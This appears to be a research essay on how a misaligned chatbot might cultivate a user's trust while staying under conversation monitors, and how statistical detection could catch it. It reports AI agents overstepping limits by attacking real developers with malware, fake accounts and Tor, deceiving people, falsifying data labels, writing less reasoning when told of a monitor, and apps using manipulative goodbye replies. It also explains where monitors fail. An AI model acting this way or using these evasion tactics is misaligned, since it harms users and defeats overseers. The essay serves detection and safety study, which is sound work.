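# How an AI that cultivates users could try to avoid conversation monitoring, and what would give it away

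## What cultivation is, and what conversation monitoring can see

Companies that run chatbots record what users and models write, and search those records for signs of danger. One threat model in AI safety (an account of how a particular harm could come about) describes a capable chatbot that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer never intended. The chatbot gradually wins over a user, gets the user to do things for it, and words its messages so that the company's search does not detect this.

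In an invented example, Martin moves to a new city and starts using a chatbot for his job applications. It has a memory feature, so it can ask on Friday how Thursday's interview went. By the third week he talks to it most evenings about his divorce and about a former manager who he says undervalued him, and the chatbot agrees. In the seventh week it asks him, as a favour, to rent a small server in his own name and copy a folder onto it. He likes the chatbot and the favour seems small, so he does it. A stranger reading the log would see nothing odd before that request.

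Cultivation means building a person's trust and dependence over time so that they will later do things for the cultivator. The word comes from espionage, where an officer may spend a year taking a source to lunch before asking for a document. Cultivation is hard to tell from friendliness because most of those lunches are ordinary, and friends also remember each other's interviews and ask favours. The difference is in the purpose, so if the prospect of the favour disappeared, a friend would carry on much as before, while a cultivator would lose interest or move on to a more useful person.

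One-off persuasion is easier to distinguish from cultivation because it works through the argument in a single exchange, and anyone who reads that exchange can see all of it. The AI's request that Martin rent the server, by contrast, may contain no argument, and it succeeds because of the six weeks of conversation before it.

Cultivation is hard to tell apart from sycophancy, which Learn Anthropic (2025), an unofficial copy of posts by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, defines as a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is true and good for them. Training can produce sycophancy with no plan behind it, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. A sycophantic model could have written everything in Martin's first six weeks, including the remark about the manager, and could have left him just as dependent. But sycophancy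 would not explain why it brought up a server unrelated to anything Martin wanted. The request therefore distinguishes the two cases far better than the warmth does, but it comes last.

### From log to police referral

Conversation monitoring covers any logging, automatic scoring, aggregate analysis or human review of chats by the company that runs the model. It begins with a log, and logs expire. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives these periods for consumer accounts:

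| What Anthropic stores | How long |
| --- | --- |
| A chat that the user deletes | Leaves the user's history at once and back-end storage within 30 days |
| Chats that the user allows Anthropic to train on | Up to 5 years, de-identified |
| Inputs and outputs of a chat that safety systems flag as a violation | Up to 2 years |
| Safety classification scores for such a chat | Up to 7 years |
| Data attached to feedback, such as a thumbs-down | 5 years |

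Anthropic introduced the five-year training period through a policy change in autumn 2025, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Some figures in the table may be out of date, because Anthropic published them before a newer privacy policy took effect on 10 September 2026.

Because cultivation is slow, it matters a great deal whether a system flags the chats early. Suppose Martin deletes his chats as he goes. If no system flags them, the first two weeks of chats are gone by the time the chatbot asks its favour. If a system does flag them, the scores can outlast the text by five years, so an investigator in year four could see that something had looked wrong but couldn't read the chats.

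Anthropic seems to have made storage compulsory for its strongest models. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a Hacker News thread by lebovic, points to a company support page that requires 30 days' retention for all traffic on "Mythos-class" models, including traffic through other companies' services. A forum thread is weak evidence of a policy. If it is accurate, business customers whose contracts bar the provider from storing anything lose that exemption for those models. The policy would not affect open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

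Once a conversation is logged, software checks it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives no retention periods for logs, but it does describe these checks. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, uses classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists. A classifier is a model that outputs a score, such as the probability that a text contains a threat. A classifier that scores one message at a time, with little or no earlier context, is a message-level detector. Hash-matching compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images, and a blocklist catches fixed words or items. These tools take little enough computing power to run on everything, and they detect things contained in a single item.

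From January to June 2026, Anthropic counted 12,614 child-safety reports from hash-matching, 2,018 from a classifier for previously uncatalogued abuse images, and 193 others. The last category, about 1.3% of the total, includes grooming, enticement, trafficking and imminent risk to a minor. It may be smaller partly because grooming is hard to recognise in conversation and partly because more users upload known images, but the counts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

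A conversation-level detector scores a whole exchange, or an account's history, and can add up weak signs. OpenAI acknowledges the need for one because a message may seem harmless alone while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse. OpenAI also links accounts, and when it bans a user it may close that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Since July 2026, Anthropic has told consumers that it may ask them to confirm their age or identity, which could make a second account easier to connect with the first.

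Another kind of analysis looks for patterns across many users rather than examining individuals. Anthropic's tool for this is Clio, and an article in Anthropic's *Consumers* help collection covers how it analyses usage patterns while protecting user data. In outline, one model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software turns the summaries into vectors (lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar) and groups the neighbours. A model then gives each group a title and a description, and analysts browse the groups without opening the chats. Clio leaves out groups with too few people, to protect privacy.

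One advantage of Clio's design is that it can pick up patterns across many users. A single chatbot talks to millions of people, far more than the few dozen a human con artist might target, and if it cultivates some of them, it may well do so in much the same way each time. Thousands of cases like Martin's could form a visible group, though a single case would fall below the privacy threshold. But detection depends heavily on what the first model includes in its summary. If the summary records only what the user wanted help with, Martin's chats will be grouped with the job applications.

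After software flags an account or conversation, trained reviewers at OpenAI look at it in context, including the surrounding messages and behaviour over time, and then dismiss it, find a violation or escalate it. OpenAI usually bans users for serious violations, and it notifies police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

### Florida and British Columbia

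Two recent cases went through this sequence with very different results.

On 26 September 2026, a woman in Lee County, Florida, allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and the next day that she had a new gun. According to investigators' account in the arrest report, as described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content. The statements were severe enough to go to a human review team, which reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested the woman at her home, and by 30 September court records listed a felony charge. Anthropic had not commented publicly, so this description of its system comes from the investigators.

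Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes two other Claude chats, both from August, that also reached police. One was about shooting at an elementary school in San Antonio and led to an arrest. The other contained a threat against Anthropic's chief executive and did not lead to an arrest. Outsiders cannot tell how many more there were, because Anthropic's report on government requests does not count referrals the company makes on its own initiative.

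The Florida messages were about as easy to detect as such messages get, because a single sentence contained an explicit threat against a named target. The British Columbia case was harder. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town of 2,700, killed her mother and stepbrother at the family home, then six people at a nearby school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 more were injured. In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed that an automated system had detected the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had examined it. OpenAI banned the account, but saw no credible and imminent planning and did not tell the police.

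Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that the user had described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the plaintiffs say OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the authorities, which OpenAI denies.

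Whoever is right about that, the detector worked. It flagged the account eight months early, but OpenAI didn't refer it. O'Leary wrote that under its revised criteria, the company would refer the same account if it found it today. The account-level system failed more plainly, because the shooter had opened a second ChatGPT account and OpenAI discovered it only after the shooter's name became public.

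### Whose conduct the monitoring is about

In both cases the systems looked at what a user said. Cultivation is something a model does to a user, so a monitor for it would have to check the model's messages for signs of it.

The published policies mostly do not describe such a monitor. OpenAI writes that its detection systems analyse "user content and behavior", and the penalties it lists apply to accounts. Anthropic's usage policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, lets the company block or modify a model's outputs when *inputs* break the rules, so the user's words trigger even this intervention on the model's side. The public statistics also concern users. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists 35,000 appeals by banned users for the first half of 2025, of which about 1,000 succeeded, along with figures for child-safety reports and legal requests.

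There are partial exceptions. Anthropic trains Claude to be less sycophantic, which targets the model, but this happens before deployment and doesn't involve monitoring users' chats. OpenAI says it has strengthened ChatGPT's ability to recognise subtle warning signs in long, high-stakes conversations. That may well help a user in distress, but it offers little protection against a model that cultivates users, because it relies on the suspect model to flag the problem.

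The companies could still examine the model's side of conversations. Anthropic keeps the outputs of flagged chats along with the inputs, OpenAI's reviewers read the surrounding conversation, and Clio's summaries can cover both speakers. The public documents don't describe a detector for what the model is doing to the user, though either company may run checks on its models' side that it does not publish.

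Martin breaks no rule for six weeks, so under the published sequence the classifiers find nothing in his messages. If the favour turns out to be illegal, the system may then flag him. The likely penalty is a ban on his account, while the model continues talking to everyone else.

The model reportedly misbehaved in the Tumbler Ridge chats. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its own safeguards, and *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes it advising the user to "be clever about it". O'Leary's letter, written seven months before the first of these reports, describes the June 2025 flag only as a violation by the user. The coaching is alarming and relevant to evasion, but the model was going along with what the user wanted, as a sycophantic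 model would, and neither report shows it pursuing a goal of its own.

### The people around the user

The user's family, friends and colleagues can also detect cultivation. They usually cannot read the chats, but they can see that Martin has stopped coming to dinner, or that there is a charge for a server on the card statement. Unlike a company that compares him with millions of strangers, they also know what he was like before.

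OpenAI has built some links between its monitoring and the people close to a user. Parents who connect their account to a teenager's cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them when its systems and reviewers see possible signs of acute distress. In April 2026 it announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact to receive notifications. Both features depend on the user showing signs of trouble. Someone whom a chatbot is cultivating successfully may show none, because he may feel better than he has in years.

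Different parties can also each hold only part of the information. Police had visited the Tumbler Ridge shooter's home several times over mental health concerns, and OpenAI had the conversations, but neither had the other's information until the shooting. It is impossible to say whether combining the two would have changed anything. The Florida woman said she used AI like a "diary", according to the sheriff, and people don't normally show their diaries to the relatives who might worry about them.

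### How much a single sign is worth

Suppose a company did look for cultivation, and noticed that some users call the chatbot their closest friend. How much should it conclude?

The odds of cultivation after seeing a sign equal the base rate, expressed as odds, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The base rate is the share of all conversations or accounts in which cultivation is happening. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the sign is if cultivation is happening than if it is not.

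In an invented example, a model has a million users and is cultivating 100 of them, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Half of those 100 call the chatbot their closest friend, and so does 1 in 100 of the other users. Even with a likelihood ratio of 50 (0.5 divided by 0.01), this sign would flag 9,999 ordinary users along with 50 cultivated ones. The chance that a flagged user is being cultivated is 50 in 10,049, or about 0.5%, so reviewers would have to read about 200 people's private conversations to find one real case.

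To reach even odds from that base rate, the company would need a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. Hash-matching can rely on a single item because a match with a known illegal image almost never happens by accident. An earnest threat against a named sheriff's office is weaker evidence, but still rare in ordinary use. Warmth is common in ordinary use, so by itself it is weak evidence of cultivation. A signature is any pattern that is more frequent in cultivation than in ordinary use, so its likelihood ratio only has to be above 1. A useful detector needs either one sign that is very rare in ordinary use or a way to combine many weak signs over a conversation.

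Scale makes this worse. O'Leary puts ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions, and a sign that 1% of ordinary people show would flag a million people in every hundred million. Nobody knows the true base rate of cultivation by chatbots, and it could be zero.

### What evidence there is

There is no publicly known, confirmed case of a deployed model cultivating a user to evade its monitors. The available evidence is indirect and comes from three sources. Records of real harmful chatbot conversations rarely show why the model wrote what it did. Research on human groomers, fraudsters and recruiters deals with clearer motives, but these people differ from chatbots in obvious ways. In laboratory tests, researchers can vary whether a model has reason to think someone is watching, but the setting is artificial.

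The lack of a confirmed case is somewhat reassuring. Journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers have strong reasons to read the chats behind a tragedy, and a crude attempt by a model to recruit its user would be hard for them to miss. But they would have no reason to look if a careful attempt did not end in tragedy, and the monitoring that companies describe publicly mostly searches for users who break the rules. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only weak evidence against this kind of cultivation, since it is nearly as likely if the cultivation happens as if it does not (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

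## Deliberate evasion or accidental resemblance: what would show that a model is avoiding monitors

Without a confirmed case, the worry that a chatbot might cultivate users and hide it rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The model has a goal that human helpers would serve.
2. The model knows or guesses that the company logs its chats.
3. The model can pursue a plan across many messages and sessions.
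4. Hiding the plan serves the goal better than asking openly.

If all four premises were true of a model, it would have good reason to cultivate people and to word its messages with the monitors in mind. If any one is false, something else must explain messages that look like hidden cultivation. Most of the 2026 evidence about the premises comes from AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks with software tools) rather than chatbots in conversation. The most useful case is an incident in a British government test.

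### The software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. From 25 to 28 July 2026, it had agents try to break into simulated computer networks and retrieve protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models made 122 runs, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions in its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in its 35 runs.

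In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub, chose an open-source project unrelated to the test, and submitted a bug fix with malware hidden inside. The change needed approval from one of the project's maintainers. The agent looked them up, emailed them under invented names, and opened a second account to pose as an independent code reviewer. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews, 2026) reports that when a bystander warned publicly about the malware, the agent denied everything, then substituted a new variant and claimed to have corrected an honest mistake. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduces AISI's diagram of the episode, which includes a summary of the model's reasoning. In it, the agent plans to delay the second account's comment by a few minutes so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".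 The maintainer refused the change. AISI's timeline covers 34.5 hours.

AISI had told the agent neither to deceive anyone nor to avoid social engineering. The testers had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left internet access open, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. AISI does not think the faulty prompt explains everything, because some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions needed for the intended solution. This is decent evidence that a current model, with those classifiers off, can put social pressure on a real person without anyone suggesting it.

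The July incident is weak evidence of cultivation, though. The agent never won the maintainer's trust or made the maintainer depend on it. It used invented people to try to make refusal awkward for a stranger who had every reason to be suspicious of new code. There is also little sign that it was hiding from AISI. It wrote its plans in reasoning that AISI could read, and it set off AISI's alarm by using Tor, an anonymising network, to get past GitHub's restrictions. The incident is mainly evidence that the agent deceived the person it wanted something from, which is different from evading whoever monitors the conversation.

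A later simulation came closer to cultivation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model, describes an AISI test in which other models simulated the internet and everyone on it. Astra sometimes built trust by making legitimate contributions to a project, such as bug fixes, so that its malicious code would later be accepted. Martin's chatbot builds trust in roughly the same way, but with sympathy. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Those counts cover every kind of out-of-scope attack, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for trust-building.

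### Goals, memory and easier routes

The idea that AIs might want human helpers is older than these agents. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that advanced AIs could kill, enslave or contain all of humanity if something pointed them toward that goal. He lists recruiting human allies as one of the means. He leaves it to other posts whether AIs would ever have such a goal. A sceptic would doubt it, because a chatbot's training rewards good replies and nothing obvious gives it an ambition that lasts from one chat to the next.

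The July incident suggests that a lasting ambition isn't necessary. AISI's agent had a task, a person stood between it and what it took to be a solution, and it tried to influence that person. But this supports the premise only for models with a task that people can obstruct. Martin's job applications don't require a server, so a chatbot that asks him for one must have got that aim from somewhere else, and there is little evidence that models have private aims of that kind. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a monitor grade the models' conduct from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, which covers actions like disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking, and Sol received 73. Neither model received any at level 4, which is for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. The monitor could have missed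 a well-hidden plan, but the actions it flagged look like overreach in pursuit of the user's own task.

Even a model with a private aim might have easier routes than cultivating people, at least if it has tools. Spending seven weeks gaining someone's sympathy is a slow way to get a server. In the same July exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six network-service providers and got through four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep software out, as iTnews reports. The Mythos 5 agent also didn't rely only on people; it planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. But some things still need a person's approval, and a chatbot that can only talk has to go through its user for anything it wants done outside the chat.

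Memory is a more technical obstacle. A model's weights (the numbers that training sets) do not change from chat to chat, so the chatbot that greets Martin on Friday knows about Thursday only from the text that the app supplies. Six weeks of chat history may be enough for a fresh copy to see how the relationship stands and carry on. But it can't see a plan that nobody wrote down, so it would have to arrive at the same plan again every evening or leave notes that a monitor could also read.

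One of AISI's agents posted public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them. OpenAI found that 43% of a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at very hard hacking problems included speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them, compared with under 4% for Astra. So models can sometimes carry a project from one run to the next over a few days. It is unknown whether a model could do this for weeks with a person who keeps bringing up new topics from their own life.

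To evade monitoring deliberately, a chatbot also has to consider who reads its chats. Models plausibly do this, since companies publish descriptions of their monitoring that a model may well have seen in training, and models do mention observation in their reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had designed those scenarios to tempt the model, which gave it many reasons to be suspicious. The figure was 0.76% in ordinary coding traffic at OpenAI, which came from a mix of models. These figures are weak evidence about whether chatbots consider who reads their chats, because suspecting a test is different from expecting a company to keep an everyday chat.

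Asking openly has considerable advantages. Martin might have rented the server in week one if the chatbot had given him a reason, and a secret that comes out damages trust more than a refused request. In AISI's simulations, Astra often (81%) tried to get the user's permission for certain actions, though it sometimes (27%) went ahead when it received only automated messages. Hiding is useful when an honest request would fail, as it would have with the maintainer, who would never have knowingly accepted malware. A chatbot would therefore have reason to hide the favours that the user or the company would refuse if they understood them.

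### Sycophancy, role-play and engagement

A chatbot that isn't trying to cultivate users can still write messages that look like cultivation. Sycophancy alone can produce the warmth and agreement. In role-play, a character written as a jealous lover will object when the user leaves because jealous lovers in stories do, even if the model has no goal of its own. (People similarly dispute whether the "Spiral Personas", mystical characters that appeared in many users' chats in 2025, are agents at all.) A company that earns money from time spent in its app also has a reason to keep any chatbot behavior that makes people stay, even if nobody there planned it.

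*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, a moment when any of these causes could be at work. The researchers held 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two coders judged whether the app's reply was manipulative. The manipulative replies included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, hints of something the user would miss, claims that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and role-played physical restraint.

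| App | Format | Advertising | Manipulative replies, of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | Many characters | Yes | 118 (59%) |
| Talkie | Many characters | Yes | 114 (57%) |
| Replika | Single companion | No | 62 (31%) |
| Character.ai | Many characters | No | 53 (26.5%) |
| Chai | Many characters | Yes | 27 (13.5%) |
| Flourish | Single wellness companion | No | 0 |

The apps' replies to goodbyes were manipulative in 37.4% of cases excluding Flourish and 31% including it. De Freitas and colleagues call the goodbyes "real farewells" in their abstract, but a model played the users and the goodbyes came from a list, so the rates describe how the apps reply to a standard goodbye and may differ from what typical users see.

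The table doesn't establish the cause. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no paid extras at the time, so its rate of zero fits the engagement explanation. But Chai, which has advertising and a large cast of characters, had the lowest rate of the other five apps, and Replika, which offers a single companion, had a slightly higher rate than Character.ai, which offers millions. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the lines come from optimising the model, from developers' prompts or from side effects of fine-tuning (further training for a particular use).

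The lines do keep people chatting. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, said goodbye, and got either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. After the neutral reply, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. After "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity explained part of the increase, but enjoyment did not. A follow-up found that this line worked about as well after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. In another experiment, people who read the exchange rated the line as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to quit the app or warn others.

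These replies don't look like part of a hidden plan. They came after four exchanges, before there was any relationship to exploit, and many were blatant. A chatbot avoiding monitors would be unlikely to write "Please don't leave, I need you!" in a logged conversation. Chatbots can evidently put emotional pressure on users without trying to conceal it, so finding such pressure in a transcript is weak evidence that the model was hiding something. The curiosity hook is harder to interpret because it is mild enough for a monitor to pass over, and the same line could come from a model carefully cultivating a user or from an app designed to keep the user talking longer.

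### The changed-belief test

One way to tell deliberate evasion from accidental resemblance is to change only the model's belief about whether it is being observed and see if its behavior changes. A model is monitoring-aware if it acts differently because it expects to be observed. No single message can establish this, because it is a claim about what caused the behavior.

Suppose researchers take Martin's chat at the start of week seven and make 1,000 copies. In half of them the model gets credible information that staff will review the conversation, and in the other half that nobody will. Everything else stays the same. They then count how often the model asks for the server:

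effect = P(asks | believes nobody is watching) − P(asks | believes staff are watching)

If the model asks in 60 of the 500 unwatched copies (12%) and in 10 of the watched ones (2%), the effect is 10 percentage points. If sycophancy or a drive for engagement had produced the request, the two rates should be about equal, because neither tendency depends on who reads the log. The same goes for most role-play, although a model playing a spy might well change its behaviour when told of an observer, without having any goal of its own. The test can therefore show that a model avoids observers, but it can't show what goal, if any, lies behind the avoidance.

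It is difficult to change only the model's belief about whether it is observed. Telling it about a reviewer also reminds it of the rules, much as a speed-camera sign reminds drivers of the limit, so the experiment needs another group of copies that are reminded of the rules with no mention of observers. The model may also disbelieve what it reads. A model that suspects it is always observed would behave well in every group, so the experiment would show almost no effect for the model that hides best. A clear difference between groups is therefore much better evidence of evasion than the lack of one is evidence against it.

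Most published work varies or measures something slightly different, a model's recognition that it is in a test (evaluation awareness). This recognition combines the belief that someone is watching with the belief that nobody real can get hurt. Expecting an observer should make a misaligned model more careful, but believing that everyone involved is simulated could make it more reckless.

### What happens when the belief changes

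A September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI reported causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they are aware of being tested. Anthropic tried something similar by suppressing a model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, according to a company account that the blogger Zvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Some misaligned behaviour rose modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, while other measures hardly changed.

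A monitoring-aware model would produce a change in that direction. Anthropic also offers an innocent explanation, that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, so suppressing the thought makes it worse at spotting bad requests. Zvi notes that the intervention reduced what the model wrote about being in a test but had little effect on its unwritten awareness, so the belief may not have changed much. The behaviour that increased was also mostly compliance with someone else's bad intentions, rather than the model pursuing its own.

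With Astra, OpenAI directly changed the model's belief about whether it was being monitored. In one evaluation, telling the model that a monitor was present could make it write disproportionately less in its chain of thought (the reasoning it produces before it answers), and a monitor that read only this reasoning then occasionally missed misconduct. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the changed-belief test for monitoring. It doesn't establish that Astra wanted to hide anything, because a writer who learns of a reader may become terser for many reasons. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), most of the company's other findings on evasion come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade. Those tests show that Astra can sometimes evade monitoring, but they are weak evidence about whether it would do so unasked.

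A more common method is to read the model's reasoning and judge what led to its behaviour. OpenAI has another model look for "oversight gaming", where thoughts about grading or monitoring appear to shape the model's conduct in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement does not establish causation. The reasoning may also leave out what matters. Anthropic describes evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized". Transformer (2026) points out that Astra verbalizes less than its predecessors did, so its true rate may be higher than the measured one.

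A model's written reasoning can be misleading about the causes of its behaviour even when it is explicit. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on weak grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. But it also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that the attacks continued even after the model was repeatedly told that the targets were real and had nothing to do with the test. This is a changed-belief test for a different belief, whether the victims are real. Anyone relying on the written reasoning would probably have concluded that the model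 attacked because it thought the people were simulated.

In Apollo's simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo does not count such low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way, because Astra often voiced suspicion of a test and Apollo had little time. OpenAI reanalysed its replayed coding tasks after setting aside those in which either model voiced awareness of a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain Astra's better record on those tasks, though unvoiced suspicion still could.

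AISI (2026) and Anthropic disagree on the same question in their separate analyses of the July incident, published in October. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's analysis, Mythos 5 launched the GitHub attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Running the same replays while changing only whether the model believes it is being observed would help to settle that. It would not show what a model does in a case like Martin's, because neither the July runs nor these replays involved weeks of friendly conversation with one user.

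## Messages that are each harmless: how evidence builds up across a conversation

None of the chatbot's messages to Martin in the first six weeks would look wrong on its own. The tactic is to keep every message below a message-level detector's alarm threshold, so that any harm comes from the sequence.

Users can do something similar to a chatbot by asking for forbidden instructions in innocent-looking parts and assembling the answers afterwards. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, count 2,095 conversations of this kind among the 48,339 attacks they used to train a detector. A reviewer who reads the answers in such a conversation together can see the forbidden instructions, whereas Martin's first six weeks of messages still look like a friendship when read together.

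Most research on harm spread over many messages concerns users who manipulate models or people who manipulate other people. Its results apply only partly to an AI that cultivates users.

### A week of friendly messages

The most relevant experiment comes from research on fraud. In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster befriends a stranger online for weeks or months, then steers the victim towards a fake investment site. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from such operations. Most were low-level workers, many of whom had survived trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust by text, and senior staff took over to ask for money. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish, translate and draft replies, but none described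 a model that ran the whole trust-building stage alone.

The researchers therefore built one, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the conversation and GPT-4o for summaries and planning. For seven days, 22 volunteers each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners and had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both partners were human, but one was the model and the other was a person with six hours of training. Both partners followed agendas drawn from scam playbooks but kept the relationship to friendship. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model succeeded with 46% of volunteers (about 10 people) and the human partners with 18% (about 4). Volunteers also reported more trust in the model (p = 0.007) and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages.

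These numbers are small, and the comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it should. The human partners were university staff doing this as part of their job, whereas a real scammer has months of practice. The model recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, and some people may have wanted the puzzle app less. Nobody tested how many volunteers would have installed an app for a stranger on the first day, so it is unclear how much the week of conversation contributed. The researchers also gave the model its goal, so the study doesn't show whether a model would start cultivating people by itself. It is decent evidence that a model can be good at building rapport once it has a reason to.

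Gressel and colleagues then tested whether safety filters would detect the friendly part. GPT-4.1 wrote 250 dialogues, each covering seven days at 30 to 50 turns a day and ending before any request for money. Three filters checked every message separately, and one flagged message was enough to flag a dialogue. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.0% of the dialogues, OpenAI's moderation tool 18.8% and Google's Perspective 1.6%. The researchers read the flagged dialogues and judged every flag to be a mistake. In one, the OpenAI tool had classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Llama Guard did flag 97.6% of a set of invented tax scams, so it can detect fraud when the messages contain threats and demands.

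The same OpenAI tool flagged 18.8% of the scam dialogues but only 0.4% of ordinary chats, or 1 in 250. Although the flags were wrong about harassment, they were 47 times as common in the scams. That ratio is fragile because a second flagged ordinary chat would have halved it. The tool may also have been reacting to affectionate teasing, which is common between people who like each other. Still, a message-level detector that fails at its own task can produce weak evidence worth combining with other signs.

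### How weak signs add up

Each further message multiplies the odds of cultivation by its own likelihood ratio, provided that the messages are independent of each other once it is settled whether cultivation is happening. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log odds after n messages = log base odds + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LRₙ

LR₁ is the likelihood ratio of the first message, LR₂ that of the second, and so on. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and each nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

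The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the sign is that the chatbot takes the user's side against someone in his life, and that this occurs in 6% of a cultivating chatbot's messages and 3% of an ordinary chatbot's. A message with the sign has a likelihood ratio of 2, which adds 0.693 nats. A message without it has a likelihood ratio of 0.94/0.97, which subtracts 0.0314 nats. If cultivation is happening, the average message therefore adds

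0.06 × 0.693 − 0.94 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.012 nats.

If the base rate is 1 in 100,000, the log odds start at about −11.5, so reaching even odds takes about 11.5 nats of evidence. At 0.01206 nats per message, that is about 955 messages, or 48 days at 20 chatbot messages a day. In Martin's case, the odds would become even in the seventh week, at about the time the chatbot asks for the server.

Over 955 messages, a cultivating chatbot would show the sign about 57 times and an ordinary one about 29 times. Someone reading the log would probably not notice the difference, but a computer can count it. If the sign appeared 50 times by chance, the odds that the chatbot was cultivating the user would still be only about 1 in 200. Because of this variation, it would take more than 955 messages to gather enough evidence for roughly half of all cultivated users.

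The request itself can be much stronger evidence than the messages before it. If a cultivating chatbot is 1,000 times as likely as an ordinary one to ask for an unexplained favour like the server, one request adds 6.9 nats, as much as 573 average messages. The weeks of weak evidence are still useful, because if a detector has accumulated 5 nats by the day of the request, the request will push its estimate past even odds.

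To avoid waiting for a fixed number of messages, a company could use the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test updates the sum after every message and stops when the sum crosses an upper threshold, which raises an alarm, or a lower one, which clears the conversation. Raising the upper threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the wait. If the two rates are right and the messages are independent, an upper threshold of 11.5 nats would raise an alarm in no more than 1 in 100,000 ordinary conversations, however long they went on.

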